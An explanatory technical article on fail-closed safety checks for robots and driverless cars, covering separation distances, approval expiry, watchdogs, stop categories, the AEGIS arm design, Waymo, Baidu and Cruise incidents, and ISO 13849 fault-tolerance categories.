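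The formula must use the longest possible reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the functional safety standards require worst-case execution times and an allowance for hardware faults. If a neural network usually takes 0.1 s but occasionally takes 0.6 s, the warehouse robot always needs 3.0 m. A check with predictable timing can therefore be more useful than one that is faster on average.

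These formulas used to be guidance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-2, includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) conclude that the formulas are now a binding part of the standard. ISO/TS 15066 itself, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), is still in print, but ISO has listed it for revision since June 2025. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the 2025 edition of Part 1, which covers the robot itself, excludes applications involving mobile platforms. The physics is the same for the wheeled warehouse robot, but its maker cannot rely on ISO 10218 alone.

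### What the distance costs in practice

In many robot cells, the robot slows gradually as a person approaches instead of stopping only at the calculated distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field, runs at normal speed when the warning field is clear, and in between scales its speed linearly with the person's distance. If the warehouse robot's fields ended at 1.5 m and 3 m, it would drive at half speed with a person 2.25 m away.

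Robots get much less work done when they must keep a large distance from people. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work beside a moving person. An arm that followed the standard speed limit completed 41 laps. The arm completed 994 with a safety filter that also used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they would come. Some of that gain came from letting the arm leave its planned path to avoid the person, which the standard version could not do. This also made the arm stray badly from its path. A second controller limits how far the arm may stray and cuts the average path error by 63%.

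### Approvals that go stale

A slow check can cause an accident even if the robot stands still while it waits. Suppose the robot takes a picture of an empty aisle and sends it to a gate that needs 2 s to decide. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time. The gate approves the drive because the aisle in the picture is empty, and the robot sets off towards someone who entered the aisle after the robot took the picture. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and relies on it later, when it may no longer hold.

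A designer can limit the damage by giving each approval an expiry time. If the picture shows the nearest person 5 m away and the robot needs 1.5 m of clearance, the person would take about 2.2 s to walk the remaining 3.5 m. The approval should therefore expire less than 2.2 s after the camera took the picture. An expiry time does not help with a worker hidden from the camera behind a rack. To detect that worker, the robot needs a sensor that is still monitoring the area when it starts to move.

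The gate could check the next action while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This would recover most of the five and a half hours of waiting, but approvals would be older by the time the robot used them. If the current action is a ten-second drive, the next approval may be ten seconds old before the robot uses it.

A slow check can safely establish that a crate contains solvent or that the heater is beside the shelf, because both will still be true ten seconds later. But a walking person's position can be out of date in a fraction of a second.

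### Controllers that issue many motions at once

Learned controllers add another delay. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, often produce a batch of motions at a time, called an action chunk. Suppose the warehouse robot's arm receives 50 motions based on one image and carries out 25 a second. The last motion happens 2 s after the camera took the image. If the gate approves the whole batch at the start, it checks the last motion against where people were 2 s before the arm makes it.

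Shorter batches reduce the delay, but the model has to run more often. The gate could instead check each motion against new sensor data just before the arm carries it out. At 25 motions a second, that leaves 40 ms per check. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts software around the model that handles the batches, validates the model's outputs and clamps them before they reach the robot. A clamp on speed uses no information about the scene, so it works equally well on old and new motions but cannot detect that someone has stepped into the arm's path.

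The robot also has to be able to stop partway through a command. AEGIS, an August 2026 safety design for a small Niryo tabletop arm, reports that the arm would finish its current command before obeying a stop. The calculation that checked the arm's position took about a ten-thousandth of that wait, so a faster check would have made almost no difference.

### Fast checks on motion and slow checks on meaning

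Motor controllers run much faster than any current language or vision model. Parma and colleagues ran their controller 500 times a second on a UR10e industrial arm. The AEGIS developers used a simple detector that looked for skin colour 30 times a second. They also timed three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One ran on a computer next to the robot and the other two ran on remote servers. The table shows how far the warehouse robot and a walking person would move during each of these times.

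| Process | Time | Robot moves | Person moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the UR10e controller | 2 ms | 3 mm | 3 mm |
| One frame of the skin-colour detector | 33 ms | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| One answer from the local vision-language model | Under 0.5 s | Up to 0.75 m | Up to 0.8 m |
| One answer from a remote vision-language model | Seconds | 1.5 m per second | 1.6 m per second |

The local model, FastVLM-0.5B, is tiny by current standards and only had to count the hands in a picture. Checking whether solvent may be left next to a heater is a harder task for a gate. Even if the local model were ten times faster, the UR10e's controller could still run up to 25 cycles while waiting for its output.

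A laser scanner can stop the robot quickly, but it can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box. Pairing a slow check on plans with a fast check on motion makes up for this, as long as the fast check never has to wait for the slow one. In PhyAgentOS, for example, planning and execution run as separate processes, and a supervisor monitors signals that show execution is still running.

### AEGIS: a keep-out distance that depends on the age of the verdict

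AEGIS deals with the time between answers from the slow check. A fixed camera watches the table, and a fast program finds the position and size of anything in the arm's way. Separately, the vision-language model counts the human hands it detects. If it detects none, AEGIS treats the obstacle as an object the arm may go around; otherwise, the arm stops.

A verdict of "object" becomes less reliable as it ages, because someone may have reached in since. AEGIS therefore keeps a score p for how likely the intruder is to be a person. Each new verdict moves the score up or down. Between verdicts, the score drifts back towards a cautious default value:

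p(t) = p_default + (p_last − p_default) × e^(−t/T),

where t is the age of the last verdict, p_last is the score just after it, and T sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence. If the tracked shape suddenly jumps or changes size, AEGIS resets the score to the default, so that a hand cannot inherit the verdict on a box.

The keep-out distance, measured from the centre of the intruder, is the sum of the intruder's radius, a small clearance, an allowance for movement during the reaction time, a margin that grows with p, and a fixed buffer. The distance starts small after an "object" verdict and grows until the next verdict arrives, while after a "person" verdict it starts large and shrinks towards the cautious default. In one run on the real arm, the distance was 158 mm while the model detected a hand and the arm stood still. Within nine seconds, a new "object" verdict reduced it to 56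 mm, and the arm went round the box.

The developers compared AEGIS with two simpler rules. One always treats the intruder as a person, and the other uses the latest verdict, however old. They simulated the arm as a moving point and ran each scenario 250 times.

| Rule | Simulation: an object stays in the way | Simulation: a hand reaches in quickly | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assume a person | Never delivered | No collisions | Never moved while the box was there |
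| Trust the latest verdict | Delivered | Some collisions | Delivered in all six runs, but entered the box's detected outline in one |
| AEGIS | Delivered every time | No collisions | Delivered in two of three runs and never entered the outline |

The results on the real arm are weak evidence for the ageing rule. Three runs are too few to show that AEGIS prevents incursions. The one incursion under the simpler rule happened after the camera lost track of the box for four control cycles, and any larger keep-out distance might have prevented it. AEGIS also had a 12 mm buffer that the other rules lacked.

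A further simulation separated the effect of the ageing rule from that of the buffer. Something the model had classed as an object turned out to be a person before the next verdict. With no buffer for any rule, AEGIS stayed clear of the person significantly more often than the rule that trusts the latest verdict. When both had the same buffer, the difference disappeared. The developers attribute this to the wider detour, which keeps the arm beside the hazard for longer and leaves more time for the situation to change. The safest rule in this test was always to assume a person was there, but the person eventually left and the test had no penalty for waiting.

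AEGIS also includes a proof that the gripper will keep a minimum distance from the intruder, but the tested version did not meet the proof's conditions. On the real arm, the buffer was 12 mm, while the proof required 46 mm. The program also measured a verdict's age from when the model answered rather than from when the picture was taken, so the keep-out distance was slightly too small. If the model gave an unreadable answer, the program counted no hands and treated the intruder as an object. The fast program would still have steered the gripper around it, but the keep-out distance applied only to the gripper. In simulation, the forearm sometimes passed through the protected space.

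## What the robot does when the check fails or does not answer

A robot waiting for approval fails closed by staying where it is. A robot already moving has to detect that its safety gate has stopped responding and then reach a safe state that its designers chose in advance. For most machines that means stopping, but a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, and a driverless car that stops at a junction can hold up an ambulance.

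### A permission signal that has to keep arriving

In a common design, the gate sends the motor electronics a "permitted" signal many times a second, and the robot can move only while these signals keep arriving. Each signal restarts the countdown on a watchdog timer. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer cuts the current to the motors and the brakes. Springs press the brakes on and an electromagnet holds them off, so losing current applies them. A software crash in the gate, a broken cable and a dead battery all stop the robot in the same way.

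The watchdog belongs at the motor end of the cable, because one next to the gate would keep receiving signals after the cable broke. It also needs its own clock, because if it shared one with the gate's processor, a clock failure would stop both the gate and the countdown.

The designer has to choose how many missed signals to tolerate. If the warehouse robot's gate sends 50 signals a second and the network loses 1% of them at random, a watchdog that trips after two missed signals in a row would stop the robot more than 400 times in 24 hours. One that trips after five would do so about once in six years, but it would react 0.06 s later, and the robot would travel another 9 cm in that time. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so both designs would stop the robot more often than this.

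The program should send the watchdog a signal only after it has completed a check. If a separate background routine sends the signals, they continue after the check has hung, and the watchdog never trips. Even when the signal depends on a completed check, the watchdog detects only a missing answer, not a wrong one.

If the safety check fails or does not answer, the robot should stop and stay stopped until a person resets it. Otherwise, a check that crashes and restarts every few seconds would make the robot repeatedly stop and start as it moves down the aisle.

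### Code that treats an error as approval

A few lines of ordinary code can undo all this. Here is a program that calls the gate before each action:

```
approved = True
try:
    approved = gate.check(action)
except Exception:
    log("gate error")
if approved:
    move(action)
```

The program works when the gate responds. If the call fails, the program jumps to the line that logs the error, and "approved" still has its starting value, so the robot moves. Programmers easily write code like this because catching an error and carrying on is good practice in most software, where a crash is the worst outcome.

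Changing the first line to "approved = False" fixes this fault but leaves a similar one. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so if the gate is a language model that returns "rejected", the program treats it as approval. The last test should accept one exact value and count everything else as a refusal. AEGIS had a fault of this kind in how it handled unreadable answers.

Even correct code cannot stop the robot if the whole computer freezes. Many motor drives keep following the last speed command they received, so a robot driving at 1.5 m/s would continue at that speed. Only something outside the frozen computer, such as the watchdog, can stop it.

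### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1.

| Category | Power to the motors | On the warehouse robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | The spring brakes clamp and the robot stops in 0.38 m | A sudden stop may topple the load |
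| 1 | On while the motors slow the robot, then off | The robot slows gently, stops in 0.56 m, and the brakes clamp | The motor controller must still work |
| 2 | Stays on | The robot slows gently and the motors hold it in place | A fault could start the motors again |

The stopping distances depend on how hard the robot brakes. A category 0 stop that takes half a second from 1.5 m/s decelerates the robot at 3 m/s². If the robot is carrying a crate 0.3 m deep whose centre of mass is 0.6 m above the deck, the crate tips forward at decelerations above about 2.5 m/s² (9.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.6), so this stop would throw it off. A category 1 stop at 2 m/s² keeps the crate upright, but the robot needs another 19 cm to stop.

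A category 1 stop relies on the motor controller when something has already gone wrong. Designers therefore add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has stopped. With a delay of 0.8 s and a motor controller that does not brake at all, the robot would travel 1.2 m before the timer cut the power and almost 0.4 m more under its brakes. The gentle stop protects the crate in the normal case, but its worst-case stopping distance is four times that of a category 0 stop, so the robot has to stay 1.2 m farther from people.

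A category 2 stop suits the pauses between actions. If the warehouse robot cut its power at each of its 10,000 daily checks, it would lose time and wear out its brakes. The motors can hold it still instead, while a separate function monitors its position and cuts the power if it moves.

Modern drives usually cut power to the motor through a function called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise sequence, and safe torque off blocks the pulses that switch them. Without those pulses, the drive cannot keep the motor turning, even though it is still connected to the battery. This avoids opening a heavy relay at every stop, but it leaves voltage inside the drive, so a technician has to disconnect the supply before working on it.

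Safe torque off does not hold anything still, so the base and the arm still need brakes.

### Where stopping is the hazard

A humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. If the watchdog cuts its power, the joints go limp and it collapses. Locking the joints helps little. If a robot with its centre of mass one metre up is leaning by 2° when its joints lock, it will be leaning by 45° about 1.2 seconds later. If it weighs 60 kg, it can hit the floor or a person with nearly 590 joules, about as much as a 10 kg crate dropped from six metres.

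ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still a working draft, an early stage of the process, so makers could not certify robots against it. The standards for conventional robots are of limited use here because they are based on the assumption that a robot without power stays put.

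Stopping an arm can be dangerous in two ways. A gripper that holds a crate by suction drops it when the pump loses power, unless a valve keeps the vacuum in. The arm's brakes can also keep a pinned worker trapped. ISO 10218-1 requires a way to move a robot's joints without drive power in an emergency. This lets rescuers push the arm away by hand, but they have to support it first, because releasing the brake on a shoulder joint lets the whole arm drop.

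These cases are the reason to approve some exit states other than an immediate stop. A humanoid could kneel or sit before it cuts its power, and an arm could lower its load. Each exit needs enough stored energy to finish and a controller that works without the gate. A humanoid is still moving close to people while it kneels, so the manoeuvre becomes a safety function, and engineers have to show that it works as reliably as the brakes it replaces.

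Road vehicles have the longest record of this problem, because they stop among other people's traffic.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also asks a remote operator for confirmation before it crosses. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the operator advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it. The car waits until the answer arrives, so remote confirmation is a fail-closed check that depends on a person.

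The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. But at about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking its cars or recalling them faster. It had been recalling some since 3 p.m. because its own depots had lost power.

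At most 829 different Waymo cars stopped, because only 829 were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 p.m. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both wrongly put the number at more than 1,500 robotaxis. That figure comes from the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo reported, which count a car again each time it stops and average about two per vehicle in the area. The figures Waymo released do not include the number of different cars that stopped.

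The count of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars that waited in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. In more than 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. KQED reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks, and SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo had at first refused to give the state any count, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company's representative cited trade secrets.

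### What the stopped cars blocked

City officials gave their account of the event in a filing in February 2026 and at a hearing on 2 March. The filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

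Three incidents affected the fire department directly. One stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters had to move a third car at the substation to make room for more engines. They encountered that car at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before requests began to arrive faster than the operators could handle them, so the backlog cannot have caused every obstruction.

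SFMTA warned that its figures come from records staff keep to run services, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. It also believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. SFMTA counted at least four times when first responders moved a car themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension kept new passengers out of the cars, but cars already on the road still had to pass dark traffic signals to reach a depot.

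### A queue shared by a whole fleet

A request for confirmation is a small burden when one car sends it. But in San Francisco, one blackout caused many cars to send requests in the same few hours, and they all depended on the same group of people. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose the cars send 200 requests a minute and the operators can answer 140 (these figures are invented, not Waymo's). The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits more than four minutes (600 ÷ 140).

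| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

Before five minutes have passed, every new request leads to a stop of more than two minutes, which California counts as a stoppage. The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 100 per minute after the tenth minute, the operators would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

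In a real fleet, unlike in this example, a waiting car sends no further requests, which limits the queue, but it can also block the cars behind it, which may then need help of their own. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately cannot work out that order. He also suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of operators would cause. Waymo's filing confirms that requests exceeded the operators' capacity, but it does not show whether poor sorting made the delays worse.

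Smith, writing before Waymo had explained the event, listed two other possible causes. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the operators' advice. Neither fits the later figures well, because the car drove on after nearly all the stops. Losing the wireless links is still a serious risk in the next emergency, because an earthquake could leave a whole fleet waiting for answers that cannot arrive.

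### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change is that its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that have this information ask for confirmation at fewer dark signals. In the illustrative queue, the backlog would stop growing with either 30% fewer requests or 43% more operators. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the March hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents, but it gave no staffing numbers and would not commit to connecting its software directly to the city's "avoid the area" messages.

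The change also removes a check. Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and its cars now cross more dark junctions without them. The company told the hearing that the 7,000 crossings had passed without incident, but the true incident rate could still be as high as one in about 2,300 crossings. An operator had also confirmed some of those crossings beforehand, so the record is better evidence for the safety of crossing with confirmations than without them.

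Outages are only one of the events that can stop many cars at once, so a fix for dark signals will not prevent them all. After dense crowds and stalled Waymo cars jammed streets on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tougher rules. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes his letter, which cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets in a storm, and that Waymo paused its service in the city again.

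Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless vehicles to run a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. This solves only part of the problem, because reaching a person does not in itself move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

### Baidu's cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a statement, police confirmed that cars had stopped and could not move and that nobody was hurt. They said the cause appeared to be a "system failure", which they were still investigating. A traffic officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in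 Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

The more specific explanations are unconfirmed. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but it gives no source. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger recalled a customer service agent blaming a network fault, which fits that explanation. It also reports that an industry insider suspected an unexpected event had set off the cars' safety self-check, which could fit too. It noted in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

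If the cloud explanation is right, Wuhan was a clearer case of failing closed than San Francisco. Waymo's cars in San Francisco were waiting for overloaded people who did eventually answer. Baidu's cars in Wuhan would have stopped because they lost a signal, as a robot does when its watchdog expires. Since the whole fleet would have relied on the same signal, every car could have stopped without any of them being faulty.

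Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to get out into moving traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Stopping kept the cars from driving into anything but left them exposed to other traffic, and the commentary also reports several rear-end collisions with the stationary cars.

After Baidu's outage, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new autonomous driving licences and told local governments to review their own programmes, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and permits resumed gradually. By August, passengers could again order Baidu's cars in some outer districts of Wuhan.

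The more lasting response is a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, which China issued on 30 July 2026 and will take effect on 1 July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes how the standard specifies what must trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre and how the car must carry it out. A car makes this manoeuvre to reach a safer condition when it cannot continue normally. According to the commentary on Wuhan, the draft submitted for approval required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. If Baidu's reported cause is correct, that rule addresses the failures in both cities.

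Shanghai has gone further on staffing. Under rules in force since 30 October 2026, operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles must send someone to a stranded car within 15 minutes. They need one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three vehicles with approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide with a disclaimer that it is not authoritative. Such ratios would have made a backlog like Waymo's unlikely, but the cost of the staff removes much of the reason for having no driver. The extra staff would not have helped in Wuhan if the link was down.

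### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

Having a car leave the traffic lane before it stops could avoid a repeat of what happened in San Francisco and Wuhan, but this remedy can also go wrong, as an earlier crash shows. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped with her underneath it.

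If the car had stayed where it first stopped, its part in the crash would have ended with the first impact. But its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. It drove about 20 feet, at up to 7 or 8 miles an hour, dragging the woman before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay stopped after this kind of crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

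Pulling over was a sensible exit state for the collision the software had inferred, but the inference was wrong. A car that always stopped and stayed in place would not have needed to diagnose the collision.

### Stopping or carrying on

The argument for stopping is that it needs few working parts. An engineer can load the warehouse robot with its heaviest crate, cut the power at full speed and measure where it stops. A few hundred such tests cover most of what can happen. Pulling over or driving to a parking bay also requires steering, power, a position estimate and a sensor that can detect whether the way is clear. The manoeuvre has to succeed just after something has failed, and that failure may have damaged one of the parts it needs.

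Supporters of stopping accept some disruption. A commentary published by the Chinese news site 环球网 after the Wuhan event says the basic logic of driverless cars is to stop rather than force a way through, and argues that occasional stalls without injuries are reasonable at this stage of the technology. Continuing to drive also carries risks. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling the risk an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones.

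The argument against always stopping is that a machine can also create hazards by standing still. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, needs a minimum requirement in its definition of a "minimal risk condition". Without one, a car that stops in a busy lane can meet the definition. He would rate a car that pauses there, in a way no human driver would, at a lower level of automation than one that keeps moving safely or gets out of the way.

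Stopping is better when the fault may have affected the sensors or when something may be under the wheels, while moving is better when only the permission is missing, the sensors still work and the machine is standing in a bad place. Telling these situations apart automatically is the hard part, and Cruise's software failed to do it.

A designer can make the choice easier by keeping the list of exits short and deciding in advance when each applies. The silent gate cannot approve an exit manoeuvre at the time, so engineers have to approve it beforehand. For the warehouse robot, the list might look like this:

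| Situation when the gate goes silent | Exit state | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in an open aisle | Brake gently and stop | Motor controller briefly, then only the brakes |
| Standing in front of a fire exit | Creep to a marked bay no more than 3 m away, then stop | Motors, steering and laser scanner |
| Arm pressing against a person | Back off a few centimetres, then stop | Arm motors and a force sensor |
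| After any collision of the wheeled base | Stop and stay until a person has looked | Only the brakes |

If two rows apply, the robot needs a fixed priority between them. A robot that has hit something in front of the fire exit should stay where it is, because staff can see the obstruction and deal with it, but every sensor may miss a person under the base. If the scanner is unavailable, the second row no longer applies and the robot stops where it is.

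The designer can also avoid some of these situations by choosing where the robot waits. The warehouse robot could request approval for the whole crossing before it enters a doorway, so that if the answer is late, it waits in the aisle instead of blocking the door. The gate can still fail while the robot is halfway through, but slow answers are far more common.

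## How one fault can defeat the check, and what redundancy adds

A fail-closed safety gate can still have dangerous failures. The watchdog, the brakes and the exit manoeuvres all depend on the gate to stop sending signals when it fails, but some faults don't stop the signals. If the gate's verdict sticks at "permitted", the signals keep arriving 50 times a second, the brakes stay off, and the robot carries out whatever the planner proposes.

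### Faults that leave the gate approving

| Fault | What happens on the warehouse robot | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Output stuck at "permitted" | The gate rejects an action, but the motors still receive permission | Reading the output back after every refusal |
| Welded relay contact | Current keeps flowing when the relay should open | A second contact, mechanically linked to the first, that signals its position |
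| Frozen sensor reading | The scanner keeps sending its last picture of an empty aisle | A counter in each picture that has to change |
| Wrong configuration file | The gate applies another robot's limits | Checking the file against the robot's serial number, then testing the limits on the floor |
| Software error | The gate skips a rule in some situations, as the Therac-25's counter did | Submitting actions that the gate should reject |

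The pulsing signal protects against a short between the permission wire and the battery, because the short stops the pulses and the watchdog trips. The more dangerous fault is inside the gate. If the memory bit that holds the verdict gets stuck, a healthy circuit can keep sending pulses, so the watchdog doesn't trip.

Scientific Technologies' *Safety Related Control Systems* (2011), a guide for machine builders, rules out ordinary relays for splitting safety signals because they "can (and sometimes do) stick". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft of the next ISO 13849-2, includes two ways to keep a pair of contacts from welding shut at the same time. The contacts can open one after the other, so that only one interrupts the current, or a fuse can limit the current through both.

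A wrong configuration file is harder to detect because no part has broken. Suppose a technician replaces the gate's computer and copies the settings from a lighter robot. The gate then uses too short a stopping distance and approves drives that end too close to people. Under the ISO draft, a company that installs a validated safety controller can skip the maker's internal checks but must still validate the settings of the controller's inputs.

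Any of these faults can last a long time. If the planner proposes ten unsafe actions a day and a technician tests the gate once a year, a gate that fails at a random moment will approve about 1,800 unsafe actions before the test. A daily test with a deliberately unsafe command, sent while the motors have no power, would cut that to about five.

### What one fault does in each category

ISO 13849 sorts the safety-related parts of a control system into five categories by how they resist faults and what they do when one occurs. The table follows Scientific Technologies' summary of the standard's European predecessor and adds an example for the part of the gate that cuts motor power. The last column gives the highest performance level each category can normally reach, on a scale from "a" (lowest) to "e" (highest).

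| Category | What one fault does | Example on the warehouse robot | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | It can disable the check | One relay that suits the load | b |
| 1 | It can disable the check, but is less likely to occur | One well-tried heavy-duty relay | c |
| 2 | It can disable the check until the next test | One relay and a circuit that regularly tests whether it opens | d |
| 3 | The check still works, but some faults stay hidden, and a second one may disable it | Two relays in series, with some monitoring | e |
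| 4 | The check still works, and the robot detects the fault in time or can tolerate further faults | Two relays in series, with thorough monitoring | e |

If one relay welds shut in a category B or 1 system, the gate can no longer stop the motors. The same is true in category 2 until the next test. In category 3 or 4, the second relay still cuts the power. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019) points out that categories 3 and 4 require the system to detect a fault only by the time it next needs the safety function. If nobody steps in front of the robot for a month, the robot may run all that time with a welded relay.

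For category 2, the standard's simplified method calls for at least 100 tests per demand on the safety function, unless the test runs at the moment of the demand and leaves enough time to stop. With ten unsafe actions a day, the robot would need 1,000 tests a day, or about one every 86 seconds.

Scientific Technologies explains that category 1 circuits are designed to prevent faults, while circuits in categories 2 to 4 are designed to detect or tolerate them. The category numbers therefore do not simply rank circuits from worst to best. Prevention can work for a door switch, which has few parts and fails in predictable ways. It is a poor strategy for a light curtain, which contains many electronic components, and a worse one for a gate that runs a neural network.

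### Diagnostic coverage and performance levels

The performance level depends on the category and on two numbers. One is the mean time before a channel fails dangerously, where a channel is a complete path from sensor to power switch. The other is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures.

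Suppose a channel has one dangerous failure per million hours, and its tests detect 90% of these failures in time to stop the robot. The other 10% amount to one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Each level corresponds to a range of such rates.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per billion hours | One robot running nonstop fails dangerously about once in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 11 years |
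| b | 3,000 to 10,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1,000 to 3,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 100 to 1,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Under 100 | More than 1,140 years |

These rates cover only random hardware failures. To control software errors, the standard prescribes how engineers should write and test the program, because a programming mistake has no wear-out rate. The rates also exclude wrong decisions by a gate that is working as designed. A gate that misses 1% of unsafe actions and receives ten a day approves one every ten days on average, which is more than four million per billion hours. Running that gate on level e hardware would barely change how often the robot does something unsafe.

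### What ISO 10218-1:2025 requires

Many descriptions of robot safety still give the 2011 rule that every safety function of an industrial robot must reach performance level d with category 3. The 2011 edition also accepted an equivalent from IEC 62061, which Texas Instruments (2022) describes as SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning that a single fault must not disable the safety function. The 2025 edition keeps both options and adds a third. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a robot may use level d or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A single channel with tests (category 2) can meet that limit.

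| Robot | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Class I (small, slow and weak) | Level d with category 3 | Level b |
| Class II (all others) | Level d with category 3 | Level d with category 3, or level d with fewer than 443 dangerous failures per billion hours |

A robot belongs to Class I only if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, it cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and it cannot press with more than 50 N. The warehouse robot moves at six times the speed limit, so it does not qualify. Ferraro and colleagues add that mobile robots will mostly fall into Class II because the weight of the base counts toward the weight limit. The standard excludes mobile applications, as Hartmann and colleagues reported, but its definition of a robot includes an arm on a mobile platform.

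The standards committee settled on the limit of 443 after a long argument. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that a single channel meets this limit with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and 90% diagnostic coverage. A category 3 robot with only 60% coverage, which the old rule allowed, needs a mean time of at least 43 years to meet the same limit. A single channel with good tests can therefore match two channels with mediocre ones. The 62-year figure also allows for the test equipment failing. Without that allowance, undetected failures would come to only about 184 per billion hours.

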